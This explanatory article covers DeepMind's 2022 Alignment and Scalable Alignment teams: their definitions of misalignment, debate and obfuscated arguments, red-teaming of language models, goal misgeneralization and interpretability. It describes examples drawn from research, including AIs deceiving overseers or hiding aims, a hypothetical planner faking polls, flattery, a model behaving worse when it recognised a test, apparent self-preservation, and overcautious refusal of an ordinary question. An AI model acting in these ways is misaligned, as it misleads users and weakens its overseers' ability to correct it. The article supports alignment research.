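# Shah and Irving's 2022 post on DeepMind's Alignment and Scalable Alignment Teams

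## The post, the two teams and their definitions of failure

On 13 May 2022 Rohin Shah and Geoffrey Irving, researchers at DeepMind, Google's artificial intelligence laboratory in London, published a job advert on the AI Alignment Forum and LessWrong, two linked websites where researchers discuss the safety of advanced AI. *DeepMind is hiring for the Scalable Alignment and Alignment Teams* (2022) invited applications to two teams concerned with artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can match people across most intellectual work. Both teams worked on alignment, the problem of getting AI systems to do what people intend. Shah led the Alignment Team and Irving led the Scalable Alignment Team. Irving had earlier worked at OpenAI with Paul Christiano and Dario Amodei on safety methods in which people and machines talk a problem through, as he told Daniel Filan in the interview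 *Preparing for Debate AI with Geoffrey Irving* (2022). One member counted about 20 to 25 full-time staff across the two teams in 2022, excluding a separate group for AGI strategy and governance.

Much of the advert explains what each team was trying to do and why, and the Alignment Team later used it as a statement of its thinking. In November 2022 Victoria Krakovna, a member of the team who posts as Vika, gathered the team's writing into a collection, *DeepMind Alignment Team on Threat Models and Plans* (2022), and put the advert at the top. The advert is the oldest item, but the others are not in date order, so she probably chose to put it first.

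Large language models were improving quickly at the time. DeepMind had just built Chinchilla, which produces text, and Flamingo, which also handles images. Developers make such systems useful in two stages. In pretraining, they have a model predict the next word across an enormous body of text and adjust it after each attempt. The task is so hard that a model which does it well acquires a general ability to continue almost any text, as *Alignment of Language Agents* (Kenton, Everitt and colleagues, 2021), a DeepMind paper with Irving as its last author, explains. In fine-tuning, people judge the model's answers, and developers adjust the model towards the preferred ones. Developers often train a second model to predict those judgements so they don't have to ask a person every time.

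The teams spoke of existential risk, the risk of human extinction or permanent loss of humanity's prospects, because members expected roughly this training method to produce AGI at a larger scale. Fine-tuning can only correct what the judges notice, and a sufficiently capable system might acquire a goal its designers never intended, seek power to achieve it, and behave well while people were watching. In 2022, one member placed the team among those who thought AI had a 10 to 50 per cent chance of ending in catastrophe. Opinions differed within the team. In *DeepMind alignment team opinions on AGI ruin arguments* (2022), eight members separately recorded how far they agreed with a list of arguments for expecting disaster, and said they were not speaking for DeepMind.

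### Two definitions

Shah and Irving wrote that the Alignment Team studied how to avoid "failures of intent alignment", which they defined as cases where "an AI system knowingly acts against the wishes of its designers". The Scalable Alignment Team worked to make "highly capable agents do what humans want", and to do so "even when it is difficult for humans to know what that is". They said this meant removing subtle biases, factual errors and deceptive behaviour that would normally escape notice, whether because people reason badly or because the system is very capable.

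The Alignment Team's definition describes a kind of event, and whether that event has happened depends on what the system knew. The Scalable Alignment Team instead states an aim, and the difficulty it singles out lies with the people doing the judging.

The distinction has its background in the 2021 paper by Kenton and colleagues, which separated behaviour alignment, where an agent behaves as a human wants, from intent alignment, where it only intends to. An intent-aligned system can still get things wrong, but it does so "by mistake, rather than out of malice", so solving this narrower problem might prevent the most damaging behaviour. But nobody knew how to define an AI system's intent mathematically, and asking the system would settle little because its answer might not be trustworthy. Shah and Irving dealt with this by replacing intent with knowledge, which helps somewhat because researchers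 can at least test whether a model has a piece of information. The Scalable Alignment Team's aim is closer to behaviour alignment, but it also takes into account that people may be poor judges of the behaviour.

Four cases show how far the definitions overlap.

| Case | Does the system knowingly act against its designers' wishes? | Does it fail to do what humans want, noticed or not? |
|---|---|---|
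| An honest factual error | No | Yes |
| Flattery that raters rewarded | Only if "knowingly" has a broad meaning | Yes |
| A lie the model knows to be a lie | Yes | Yes |
| Obedience to a mistaken instruction | Usually not | Yes, if "want" means "want after reflection" |

The simplest kind of failure is an honest error. Google DeepMind's later safety plan, *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (Shah, Irpan and colleagues, 2025), gives the example of an AI system that failed to recognise sarcasm and passed on, as serious advice, a suggestion to add glue to pizza so that the cheese would stick. The plan classes this as a mistake rather than misalignment, but the Scalable Alignment Team also wanted to remove factual errors.

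Flattery is harder to classify. If raters tend to score an answer higher when it agrees with them, and the model learns to agree, its behaviour goes against the designers' wish for honest assessments even though their own training procedure rewarded it. Whether the model *knows* this is doubtful, since it may only have a habit of agreeing. Shah and colleagues describe an experiment in which users asked a model to comment on an argument and mentioned whether they liked it. The model's assessment matched the user's opinion 80 per cent of the time, which shows a strong tendency to agree but not what the model knew about its designers' wishes. The question hardly matters for the Scalable Alignment Team, because it was looking for faults such as a bias that raters share and fail to notice.

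A deliberate lie falls under both definitions, but the teams would have approached it differently. Irving told Filan that one part of the problem is whether models will deceive people and ignore any procedure for explaining themselves. He mostly worked on another part, which is how people can check an explanation that would be far too long to read in full, assuming that models roughly try to explain themselves.

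Whether a system fails by following a mistaken instruction depends on what "want" means. If a designer orders a change that she would reject if she understood its effects, a system that makes the change has done what she asked. But it has failed by Irving's standard, which was "good answers that we endorse after reflection". Kenton and colleagues list other possible standards, including informed preferences, well-being and the values of society. They also ask whose wishes should count: those of one person, a company, a country or everyone. Shah and Irving did not choose between these in the advert. They wrote "designers" in one definition and "humans" in the other, so a system that manipulates the public on its designers' orders would pass under the Alignment Team's definition but fail under the Scalable Alignment Team's.

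A system also can't escape the difficulty by overruling people for their own good. Shah and colleagues imagine an AI planner that gives every neighbourhood of a new city the same layout, convinced that the residents would agree "if they knew better". It invents polls and hides complaints to get its way. The planner is knowingly acting against what its designers asked for, even if it might claim to be serving what people would want after reflection.

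### What "knowingly" means

In March 2023 Krakovna and Shah published slides on the Alignment Team's strategy, which DeepMind did not officially endorse. One hope they listed was that the most harmful outcomes are those in which an AI system "knows" that people do not want what it is doing, so that safety work can concentrate on such cases. This focus would help because that knowledge has to be somewhere in the system, and researchers might find it by questioning the model or studying its internal workings.

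A commenter thought this assumption was less safe than it looked. It seemed to rely on something like common-sense morality acting as a check, which a strong AI might get around by persuading itself or its overseers, or by working indirectly. A team member, writing in a personal capacity, replied that an AI looking for ways to persuade itself or its overseers is already doing what the team wants to detect and stop. The team member also described a more modest hope, that "the facts of the matter are present to be detected", whether or not anyone succeeds in detecting them. This answers the point about self-persuasion fairly well, at least for a system that sets out to persuade itself, but it does little to address the worry that detection will fail.

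John Wentworth, an alignment researcher, had raised a more basic difficulty the previous August. In *Oversight Misses 100% of Thoughts The AI Does Not Think* (Wentworth, 2022), he argued that an AI could kill everyone without ever thinking about killing anyone. He compared this to the Hawaii chaff flower, which died out because people built nearby without thinking about it. An overseer who searches an AI's reasoning for hostile thoughts will find none if the harm is a side effect of some other large project.

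Shah replied in the comments that while an AI runs on computers that people watch and can switch off, easy plans, such as asking for more resources, would often expose it. He argued that if it instead chooses more laborious plans that do not expose it, either it is thinking about what people will notice, or training has given it habits that have the same effect, in which case an alert overseer might have caught them forming. Shah allowed that the overseer might not be clever enough. He had more sympathy with Wentworth's claim about an AI already loose on the internet, on machines that nobody supervises.

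Another commenter, leogao, clarified the disagreement by distinguishing three cases. An AI might intend the harm, foresee it as a side effect and not care, or fail to foresee it, either through negligence or because nobody could have. The Alignment Team's definition covers an AI that foresees the harm and acts anyway, so Wentworth's argument counts against it only to the extent that the danger comes from harm the AI does not foresee.

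By 2025 Shah and colleagues had classified that remaining danger under mistakes, citing Wentworth, and left it out of their plan. They judged that ordinary safety engineering, such as testing and staged release, makes severe harm from mistakes much less likely than severe harm from misalignment, with possible exceptions in military use and in research on new technologies. This is persuasive for the systems they were considering, which roughly match the top one per cent of skilled adults on a wide range of non-physical tasks. They deferred the novel risks of superintelligence to later work. Wentworth was arguing about AI so much more capable than people that it need not consider their resistance, although he thought even slightly superhuman systems might qualify. The two sides disagree more about how powerful an AI must be before it can ignore people than about the word "knowingly".

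The 2025 plan also broadened the meaning of misalignment considerably. Shah and colleagues still define it as an AI system knowingly causing harm against the developer's intent, but they count a system as knowing if the harm has what they call an intrinsic reason, one present in the system or its training. The model need not be able to state the reason, as long as researchers could train a probe, a small program that reads the model's internal activity, to detect it. A joke about death told to someone at a funeral counts as a mistake rather than misalignment, because nobody had told the system where the user was. A loan-scoring system's bias against a minority counts as misalignment, as does flattery, since some part of the model infers the user's opinion and this affects the answer.

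This makes the definition easier to test than one based on "intent". But the same paper treated misalignment separately from mistakes because in misalignment "the AI is an adversary", and a biased loan-scoring system, though harmful, is hard to see as an adversary. Reading "knowingly" so broadly brings the Alignment Team's old definition much closer to the Scalable Alignment Team's. Other definitions leave out "knowingly". The expert assessment *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) defines misalignment as a propensity to behave in ways that conflict with the intentions of developers, users, communities or society, depending on the context. One of its examples is a chatbot that told a user it could blackmail and ruin them. Nobody intended the threats, so they fit that definition whether or not the chatbot knew this.

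Irving has come to doubt a related distinction. In an interview on 29 June 2026, he told Tom Reed, a host of the 80,000 Hours podcast, that he did not know what it means to ask whether a model is "intrinsically evil" or only playing a role. He thought a model that took over the world while regarding it as a game would be about as bad as an intrinsically evil one. On a strict reading, such a model may not *knowingly* do harm, because it does not believe its actions are real. On the 2025 reading it does, because the role comes from inside the model. Irving's example gives some reason to prefer the broader reading, even though it is less precise, because a definition meant to pick out the worst outcomes should include this one.

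### Generating approaches and making them scale

Shah and Irving also divided the work by stage. The Alignment Team was to generate approaches to alignment, and the Scalable Alignment Team was to make those approaches keep working on larger and more capable models. The Alignment Team therefore ran many small projects at once, while the Scalable Alignment Team ran fewer and tried the most promising approaches on the strongest models available. These were mainly methods in which AI systems criticise their own answers.

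The division by stage does not neatly match the two definitions. Techniques for catching knowing deception also need to work on large models, and someone has to invent the techniques for exposing subtle errors. Shah and Irving called the division very rough, and by March 2023 the slides instead described the Scalable Alignment Team as mostly working on building aligned models and the Alignment Team as mostly working on ways to detect dangerous ones.

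They acknowledged that the Alignment Team used conceptual and abstract arguments to judge whether a technique could plausibly scale, which let it work much faster "at the cost of getting less useful feedback from reality". Shah tried to limit this drawback through hiring. When a commenter asked whether scientists on conceptual projects needed practical skill in machine learning, he said they needed some, because he did not trust conceptual reasoning from people with very little understanding of how AI systems work in practice.

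Irving gave Reed an example of what such feedback can turn up. In about 2022 DeepMind researchers had a model called Sparrow that answered factual questions and was fairly good at avoiding racist statements. They then trained it on some poetry. It still avoided racism in its factual answers, but it would readily write appalling racist poems. Someone might have predicted this without training the model, but people who haven't seen such a failure can more easily believe that good behaviour carries over to a new kind of task.

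Methods that let a little human judgement steer a powerful system also make the system more useful, and Irving agreed with Filan that his work on large models risked bringing AGI closer. He accepted the risk because he did not think preventing deception would be enough. A model might be honest about simple things and still be unable to explain a decision based on 100 terabytes of data.

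## The Scalable Alignment plan: AI systems that criticise themselves

The Scalable Alignment Team's plan responded to three ways Shah and Irving thought fine-tuning on human judgements could go wrong. The judges might be unreliable because they miss a subtle error, reason with a bias or know too little about the task. The model's reasoning might be hidden, so that judges approve an answer without knowing why the model gave it. And a model that reasons well in training might behave badly in situations that training did not cover.

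They proposed a remedy for each. Judges would get help from other people, including experts and the wider public, and from the AI systems, which would explain their reasoning, cite evidence and argue against their own answers when these were wrong. Researchers would make explanations match the reasoning that produced the answer, either by getting models to reason openly or by studying their internal workings. They would also red-team the models, which means searching for inputs that make them fail.

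Shah and Irving thought none of this would be enough by itself, for four reasons. If judges get help but the model's explanations don't match its real reasoning, the model can rationalise, settling on an answer and then making up a justification. If the explanations do match but judges get no help, judges will have far too much to read. Doing both would still miss rare failures. Red teaming depends on both, because someone has to be able to recognise a failure.

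### Early projects and the four claims

The team's first projects give some evidence on these claims. *Teaching language models to support answers with verified quotes* (Menick, Trebacz and colleagues, 2022) describes GopherCite, a model that backs each answer with a word-for-word quotation from a web page. It searches Google for the question, drafts many answers from the results, and shows the one scored highest by a second model trained on human preferences. Human raters judged that the answer was a reasonable reply and the quotation was enough to support it for 80 per cent of a set of factual questions and 67 per cent of a set that asked for explanations. When the system declined to answer the third of questions it was least sure about, the figures rose to 90 and 80 per cent.

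GopherCite makes a judge's work easier, but it can rationalise, because it writes the answer before choosing the quotation. Menick and colleagues did not try to guarantee that the quotation reflected the model's reasons. A quotation can also support a false answer if the page is wrong or the extract is misleading. Filan suggested to Irving that the training rewarded convincing-sounding evidence. Irving replied that showing where the model's answers came from would require studying its internal workings, and that later systems would let an opponent respond with other quotations.

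Rationalisation does not always matter, though. A mathematician may guess a theorem before proving it, and the proof is just as good. Similarly, a judge who only wants to know whether an answer is right can check the argument for it without knowing how the model reached that answer. But to predict what the model will do next time, the judge needs to know the model's real reasons for its answer.

Shah and Irving's claim that complete explanations would be too long is hard to dispute. They expected that some might run to terabytes, and one terabyte of plain English is roughly 170 billion words, which would take a person more than a thousand years to read without stopping. Somebody therefore has to choose what the judge sees, and an honest model that chose badly could mislead the judge as much as a dishonest one.

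In *Red Teaming Language Models with Language Models* (2022), Perez, Huang and colleagues looked for rare failures by having one language model question another. They used DeepMind's model Gopher to write 500,000 questions for a chatbot built on the same model. A smaller model, trained to recognise offensive language, flagged 18,444 of the replies, or 3.7 per cent. They then trained the questioning model with a reward for provoking such replies, which raised the rate to over 40 per cent. But the model had mostly learned to repeat one kind of question, with 78 per cent of its questions containing the word "invisible", as in asking what someone would do if they were invisible.

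Sparrow, the chatbot that later wrote racist poems, combined human red teaming with cited evidence. In *Improving alignment of dialogue agents via targeted human judgements* (2022), Glaese, McAleese and colleagues gave it 23 rules, such as not offering financial advice. They asked people to make it break a particular rule and used the results in training. Sparrow still broke the rule in 8 per cent of these conversations, and its evidence supported its factual answers 78 per cent of the time. The poems support the claim about missed failures, because judges who saw only factual answers could not correct the poems, however well they understood the model's reasoning.

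Reed objected that more capable models should generalise better. Irving replied that Claude Fable, a far newer model from Anthropic, had treated an ordinary question about his rental contract as a possible cyberattack and refused to help. This shows that training can still generalise badly, although here the model was too cautious rather than harmful.

The claim that red teaming needs the other remedies is true only of some failures. Perez and colleagues could recognise insults without debate, and a short program can spot a leaked social security number. The detector doesn't have to be very accurate. Irving told Filan that it mainly had to avoid missing failures, since people could check whatever it flagged. This works as long as those people can recognise a failure. They would need help to find a subtle error in a long argument, and the team's main proposal for providing it was debate.

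### How debate works

In *AI safety via debate*, Irving, Christiano and Amodei (2018) proposed training two AI systems against each other in a game. Both answer the same question, then take turns making short statements, and a person decides which of them said the most true and useful things. Because one system's gain is the other's loss, each has a reason to expose the other's mistakes.

Their example is a question about where to go on holiday. One debater, Alice, suggests Alaska, and the other, Bob, suggests Bali, which sounds warmer. Alice points out that the judge's passport won't arrive in time for Bali. Bob answers that an express service takes only two weeks. The judge may change her mind after every statement. The debate ends when one side can say nothing more to change it, without anyone listing all the advantages of each place. Alice can't switch her answer to Hawaii, because that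 would concede that Bali is better than Alaska.

The judge therefore sees only a small part of what the debaters could have said. With five possible replies at each of eight turns, there are 5⁸, or 390,625, possible transcripts, and the judge reads one. That transcript represents the rest only if the possible replies include everything relevant and training produces debaters that always choose their best reply. If Alice wins under those conditions, she would have won whatever Bob said. Checking this directly would mean reading 625 transcripts, one for each combination of replies Bob could make in his four turns. But if Bob overlooks a reply on his last turn that would have beaten her, the judge will reach the wrong conclusion and have no way of knowing.

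Irving and colleagues also used complexity theory, the study of how much time and memory problems require, to work out what such a judge could decide in principle. They modelled the judge as a program that runs in polynomial time, meaning its running time grows no faster than some fixed power of the question's length, such as its square. By itself, this program can only solve fairly easy problems. If an AI system gives it solutions, it can also settle problems whose solutions are hard to find but easy to check. With two debaters who play perfectly, and enough turns, it can settle any problem in PSPACE, the class of problems that a computer can solve with a polynomial amount of memory and unlimited time. One such problem is perfect play in a version of Go with a limited number of moves.

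The debaters achieve this by narrowing their disagreement. Suppose Alice says how many prime numbers there are up to about a million, and Bob thinks she is wrong. She has to give separate counts for the lower and upper halves of the range. If her total is wrong, at least one of these counts must be wrong too, and Bob says which. After about 20 such steps, one number is left, and the judge only has to check whether it is prime.

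No real system plays perfectly, and Irving and colleagues called the result an analogy. In practice debate depends on their central claim, that it is harder to lie than to refute a lie. Their only experiment was small. The judge was a program that had to identify a handwritten digit from six pixels of the image, and debate raised its accuracy from 59.4 to 88.9 per cent.

### Flaws that neither debater can find

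Experiments with people soon cast doubt on the central claim. While at OpenAI, Irving hired the researcher Beth Barnes to run debates in which people argued about physics problems in front of a judge who did not know the answer. He told Reed that Barnes kept finding ways for the dishonest side to win and changing the rules to prevent them, until she found one she could not prevent. The dishonest debater would give a long, complicated argument containing a mistake that neither side could find. The honest debater could only say that there was probably a mistake, and the dishonest one could ask why nobody could point to it. Researchers call this the obfuscated arguments problem.

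Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues (2025), in *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate*, give a mathematical example. Alice takes a huge number that is the product of two primes and claims that it is prime. She divides the smaller numbers into ranges and says that no range contains a factor. Both debaters can use a quick standard test to show that the number isn't prime, so Bob knows that Alice's claim about at least one range is false. But the test doesn't reveal the factors, and finding them is so hard that a widely used form of encryption relies on the difficulty. Bob has to guess which range to challenge, and if he guesses wrong, Alice can defend a true statement.

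*Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate* (2023) offers one way round this. Under its rules, the debater arguing for the correct answer can expect the larger reward even with limited computing time and an opponent whose time is unlimited. However, the debaters must write out the whole argument in a form that a person could check. For a large piece of software, they would have to document how and why every part works. In *AGI Safety and Alignment at Google DeepMind*, Shah, Farquhar and Dragan (2024) said they wanted the honest debater's work to depend instead on the length of an argument that an AI system could follow, which may be much shorter than one a person could check.

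Brown-Cohen and colleagues instead make Bob's task easier. Alice still breaks her claim into smaller ones, but Bob no longer has to find the false one. He estimates the probability that each is true, and Alice has to pick one and say whether his estimate is too high or too low. They then debate that smaller claim in the same way, until they reach a claim a person can judge. Alice scores more the further Bob's estimate is from the truth, but only if she is right about the direction.

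Suppose Alice makes ten claims and knows that one is false, but not which. Bob can say that exactly one is false and give each a 90 per cent chance of being true. Whichever claim Alice picks is probably true, in which case Bob's figure is only ten percentage points out. If she tries the same trick at the next step, his error shrinks to at most one point, and she gains almost nothing by hiding the flaw.

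The paper proves that in this game, an honest Alice who can answer all the smaller claims can expect to come out ahead whatever Bob does, provided that her argument is stable. It also proves that for any dishonest Alice, Bob has a strategy that keeps her average reward low without needing much more computing power than she has.

An argument is stable if small doubts about its parts cannot cause a large doubt about its conclusion. If each part has a probability of at most ε of being wrong, the probability that the conclusion changes must be at most ρ × ε, where ρ is a fixed number. Brown-Cohen and colleagues give the example of a claim that most studies find a drug effective, when two thirds of them do. A quarter of the favourable studies would have to be wrong before the majority disappeared, so ρ is 4. By contrast, if an argument has 100 steps that all have to be right, a 1 per cent doubt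 about each could add up to certainty that one of them fails, so ρ is 100. The rules set a value of ρ in advance, and Bob can defeat a correct argument if its ρ is higher. The method therefore tends to reject some true claims instead of accepting false ones.

The guarantees also weaken quickly as arguments get larger. An honest Alice is guaranteed a reward of only 1/ρ^(d+1), where *d* is the number of times the debaters break a claim down. With ρ at 4 and five levels, this is 1/4,096. The last round alone can be worth up to 1, so the training signal may be weak by comparison. The limit on Bob's computing effort includes the factor 2^(3q), where *q* is the number of smaller claims at each step. The factor is 64 for two claims and over a billion for ten. These are worst-case figures, and actual training might do better.

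The theory is still changing. The July 2026 version of the paper corrects an error in the main theorem caused by an earlier draft's definition of stability, and *How to Have a Sensitive Debate* (2026) studies the stability condition further. Irving, a co-author of the 2025 paper, told Reed in June 2026 that there was still no good solution to obfuscated arguments. He thought the problem could affect any method that uses AI to help supervise AI, if developers pushed the method past the point where people can reliably check the results.

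### Experiments with judges

Kenton, Siegel and colleagues (2024), in *On scalable oversight with weak LLMs judging strong LLMs*, tested debate with language models as both debaters and judges. The debaters were Google's Gemini Pro 1.5, and the judges were either the same model or weaker ones. On nine sets of two-choice questions, the researchers compared debate with letting the judge answer alone and with consultancy, in which a single model argues for an answer and the judge asks it questions.

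Debate beat consultancy on every set of questions. The researchers acknowledged that this was a low bar, because the consultant had to argue for the wrong answer half the time. When only the debaters could read an article, debate helped the judge, but giving the judge the article helped more. On questions where everyone had the same information, such as mathematics and logic problems, debate had little or no advantage over the judge answering alone.

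The results were more encouraging when a model could choose which answer to defend. In consultancy, judges were just as likely to believe a model that had chosen wrongly as one that had chosen correctly. In debate, they were much better at spotting a wrong choice and only slightly worse at accepting a correct one. This matters for training because a judge who rewards whichever answer the model chooses will reinforce its mistakes.

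Shah, Farquhar and Dragan were fairly sober about these findings, because debate can only succeed in the long run if stronger debaters make judges much more accurate, and they had seen limited evidence of that. They blamed the judges, since the debaters' arguments seemed good, and planned to train better judges before training the debaters. The 2024 experiments used debaters that hadn't been trained to win debates, so the results are weak evidence about the 2018 theory, which assumes debaters that already play well. An earlier project by Radhakrishnan, which Kenton, Siegel and colleagues cite, trained both debaters and judges and reported promising results, but only on one set of reading-comprehension questions.

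In February 2025, Shah set a public target in a job advert for Google DeepMind's AGI Safety and Alignment Team, which had grown out of the two 2022 teams. He hoped to show some form of debate outperforming strong baselines on a realistic, challenging task by the end of the year. This was one of six goals, and he guessed that the team would achieve four or five of them. *A Summary of Recent Work (July 2026)* (Shah and Farquhar, 2026) reported that most of the team's oversight work now went into debate experiments, which had not yet been published. Outsiders therefore cannot check whether the team met its target, though it would hardly have put more effort into debate if it thought the idea had failed.

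Shah and Farquhar did describe a published study of human raters, *Human-AI Complementarity*, in which people checked facts in AI output. Evidence gathered by an AI system helped them a lot. When they also saw the system's reasoning and how confident it was, they could come to trust it too much, which made them less accurate. This complicates the 2022 plan, under which models would both cite evidence and explain their reasoning. It counts less against debate, where an opponent would attack the reasoning. Evidence also mattered in earlier experiments with human consultants, where, according to *Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* (2026), many of the judges' errors arose because the consultant obscured the relevant evidence.

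### Written reasoning and Irving's view in 2026

Many models now write out their reasoning before they answer, which gives researchers a new way to try to match explanations to real reasoning. Shah and Farquhar accept that this text is often unreliable when a task is easy enough for the model to do without it. They think it is much more informative when the task is too hard to do without it, and they want developers to keep it readable for as long as possible.

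Irving has more doubts about relying on written reasoning. He told Reed that people often reach an answer by intuition and work out the reasons as they talk, and that models do this too. The two views are compatible, but tasks that are hard for today's models will be easy for stronger ones, so the stronger models' written reasoning may explain less of what they do.

Researchers can also test a model's answers without trusting its explanations. Shah and Irving mentioned cross-examination, in which one AI system explores what its opponent would have said in other circumstances. Shah, Farquhar and Dragan describe a later study, led by Farquhar, of a very simple version. It found that inconsistency between a model's answers can help predict which are false.

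In 2022 Irving told Filan he was fairly confident that models would come to criticise themselves, though less sure how. By June 2026 he had left DeepMind and helped found Resolution, an alignment research organisation, and he told Reed that all the leading AI companies now had models supervise models in some form. He thought this might work, but he also thought nobody could yet prove that any of the methods in use would keep working for systems much more capable than people, even in a simplified mathematical setting. Experiments were of limited use because models' debates lost accuracy after a couple of exchanges, whereas people can argue for hours.

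Irving compared the danger to training a Go program against a weak opponent whose play never improves. The program learns moves that beat this opponent and then loses badly to a strong one. A model trained to satisfy a judge it can fool might learn to win approval without being right. Irving expected developers to notice and fix a model that had become bad at its work, but they might not get the chance to fix one that had learned to seek power.

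## The Alignment Team's portfolio and what became of it

While Irving's team focused on debate and related methods, the Alignment Team let its members choose their own projects. According to DeepMind's 2022 advert, a member who wanted to start a project had to convince their manager that it would reduce existential risk about as well as anything else they could do, and then find enough collaborators. Each project needed a theory of change, an explicit account of how it would reduce that risk. This requirement was meant to keep people from working on interesting conceptual questions that had no bearing on the situations the team feared. Members had very different views on alignment, and trying to settle a disagreement with a colleague could count as a project.

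Shah and Irving listed seven projects then under way. Three were mainly conceptual:

- studying how AI might become so sophisticated that people could judge only its results, and no longer its methods or reasoning
- examining arguments about how difficult alignment is, and how likely various plans are to succeed
- comparing ways of dividing the alignment problem into parts

The other four were mainly empirical:

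- demonstrating "inner alignment failures", in which a system learns the wrong goal even though its training feedback was right
- explaining grokking, a jump in a network's test performance long after its training performance has become perfect
- developing interpretability tools for large language models
- measuring how useful process-based feedback, which rewards good steps as well as good results, is on an existing benchmark

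The empirical projects are easier to follow because they led to experiments whose results outsiders can examine.

### Goal misgeneralization

Shah and Irving wanted demonstrations like those in an earlier paper, probably *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2021). In that paper's best-known experiment, an AI system played CoinRun, a video game in which a character has to reach a coin. During training, the coin was always at the far right of the level. When the researchers moved it, the character ran past it to the end. The system had learned to go right, which had always earned the reward.

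The team published its own examples in October 2022. *Goal Misgeneralization* (Shah, Varma and colleagues, 2022) describes a system that controls a character in a three-dimensional world. The character gains points for visiting coloured spheres in the correct order, which changes each time, and loses points for visiting the wrong one. In training it often had a partner that knew the order, and it learned to follow this partner. The researchers then substituted a partner that always took a wrong order. Although the system could observe its past rewards, the character followed the new partner skilfully around the obstacles and kept losing points, so it scored worse than if it had done nothing.

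When the researchers instead turned the system's view upside down, the character got stuck near the edge of the map. They did not count this as goal misgeneralization because the system was no longer doing anything competently. Under their definition, the system's behaviour must fit some goal other than the intended one. The system must also still be capable of the intended task, meaning that a little prompting or extra training would get it to do the task well. It does not have to represent the other goal internally or desire anything.

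Specification gaming has a different cause, which is incorrect feedback. If the designers had awarded points for touching any sphere, for example, the character could have earned them by circling one sphere forever. In the real experiment the feedback was correct, but visiting the spheres in order and following the partner both earned full marks in training, so the feedback could not distinguish between the two goals.

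Designers can reduce specification gaming by correcting the feedback. To address goal misgeneralization, they can make training more varied, which the team found worked in CoinRun. But someone has to think of the relevant variation beforehand, and some conditions, such as the absence of a major world war, stay the same throughout training.

It can also be hard to tell which problem has occurred. OpenAI's InstructGPT, a language model trained to be helpful, truthful and harmless, gave detailed advice on stealing from a grocery shop. Shah, Varma and colleagues suspected that its training had mostly involved innocent questions, for which an informative answer was always good. But OpenAI had told its raters to put helpfulness first, so they may have preferred the harmful answer, in which case the feedback was at fault. One of InstructGPT's developers guessed that the raters had disagreed, and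 the researchers did not settle the question.

By March 2023 both problems were part of the team's threat model, its account of how catastrophe was most likely to happen. Members expected a mix of the two to produce a power-seeking system, with slightly more of the risk coming from goal misgeneralization. They thought this would happen mainly during fine-tuning, because the tasks used there reward planning. They also expected interpretability to be too difficult to reveal the system's hidden aims. Decision-makers might then miss or ignore the warning signs.

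The 2022 paper explains why a system that behaves well in training could still have an unintended goal. One system might do its task as intended, while another has a different goal but behaves well to avoid being shut down. Both behave identically in training, so even perfect feedback on their behaviour cannot favour the first over the second. This argument shows that the failure is possible, but not how likely it is. Most of the paper's experiments don't show its likelihood either, because the researchers designed them to produce the failure.

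Some suspicious behaviour in tests of newer models has had more ordinary explanations. Shah and Farquhar report that the team traced one model's apparent attempt to preserve itself to ambiguous instructions. Gemini, Google's main family of models, sometimes behaved worse when it recognised a safety test, because it treated the test as a measure of strategic skill. Neither is a clear case of a model with a bad goal, but an observer could easily mistake such a misunderstanding for one. These cases provide little evidence about a model that hides its aims well, since the team considers it extremely hard to build a test that such a model could not fool.

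### Grokking

The team hoped that a theory of grokking would help researchers predict when a model was about to gain a new ability. In *Explaining grokking through circuit efficiency* (2023), Varma, Shah and colleagues worked mainly with small networks that learned addition on a clock with 113 hours, where 100 plus 20 makes 7. A network trained on some of the 12,769 possible sums can either memorise the answers or learn a general method, and both give perfect results on the training examples.

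Training puts two opposing pressures on the network. It rewards confident correct answers, which generally require larger parameters, the adjustable numbers inside the network. But a common technique called weight decay penalises large parameters. Training therefore tries to minimise

L = E + α × ½P²

where E is the error on the training examples, P is the overall size of the parameters and α is the strength of the penalty. A mechanism inside the network, or circuit, is efficient if it produces confident answers with small parameters. The network learns to memorise first because that is quicker. If the general method is more efficient, training can still reduce L by strengthening it and weakening the memorised answers, and test performance then jumps.

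The general method needs no changes to cover another sum, whereas memorising gets more costly with each one. Varma and colleagues inferred that there must be a critical number of examples at which the two are equally efficient, and they confirmed four predictions:

- Networks that could only memorise, because their training answers were random, needed larger parameters to reach the same confidence as the number of examples grew. Networks using the general method did not.
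- A network that had mastered the task lost its ability when training continued on too few examples. Its test accuracy fell from 100 per cent to almost zero, with a sharp threshold. The team called this ungrokking.
- The strength of weight decay made no difference to the accuracy a network ended up with after ungrokking.
- Near the critical number, some networks improved late in training but only partly. At least 6 of 200 runs clearly showed this "semi-grokking", and one example reached 83 per cent accuracy.

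Ungrokking is the most impressive result, since nobody had reported it before and the theory predicted where it would happen. Semi-grokking is weaker support, because the theory allowed for it without requiring it. The explanation is incomplete, because other researchers have seen grokking without weight decay. Varma and colleagues attribute those cases to some other pressure with a similar effect. The explanation also depends on there being two clearly separate kinds of solution, while a language model combines many mechanisms that it learns at different speeds.

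In October 2024 Shah, Farquhar and Dragan wrote that the hoped-for safety benefit had mostly not appeared, although the findings might still help to detect new abilities. The team stopped investing in this kind of research because other work looked more promising. Shah wrote in Google DeepMind's February 2025 advert that he still considered the explanation of grokking the best anyone had produced.

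### Interpretability

The team had reasons to doubt that interpretability would succeed. In *DeepMind alignment team opinions on AGI ruin arguments*, several members agreed that researchers understood very little of what happens inside large models, and one was unsure whether they would understand more or less in future. The group still listed expanding interpretability work among the possible implications of the exercise. If researchers could read a model's reasoning, they might detect deception that its behaviour did not reveal.

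Earlier researchers had traced circuits in small language models, including one with 117 million parameters. *Does Circuit Analysis Interpretability Scale?* (Lieberum, Rahtz and colleagues, 2023) tried the same techniques on Chinchilla, which has 70 billion parameters, to study how it answers multiple-choice questions. On a standard test with four options, Chinchilla picked the right letter 68 per cent of the time. A 7-billion-parameter version got 26 per cent, about the same as guessing, but 32 per cent when the researchers scored the text of the answers instead of the letters. The smaller model had some of the knowledge but apparently could not connect an answer to its letter.

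The researchers used activation patching to find the components that make this connection. They ran Chinchilla on two questions with different correct letters, copied a component's activity from the first run into the second, and checked how far the output moved towards the first question's letter. Of 5,200 components, 45 accounted for 80 per cent of the total direct push towards the correct letter. Copying all 45 together recovered most of the model's performance on the six topics the researchers had chosen, all of which Chinchilla was good at.

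Explaining what the components did was harder. Some seemed to identify the *n*th item in a list and copy its label. But when the researchers replaced A, B, C and D with random letters, a simplified version of this mechanism recovered only a third to a half of the performance. The study showed that the techniques still worked on a model of this size, but it gave only a partial account of a narrow skill and did not cover how Chinchilla determined which answer was right.

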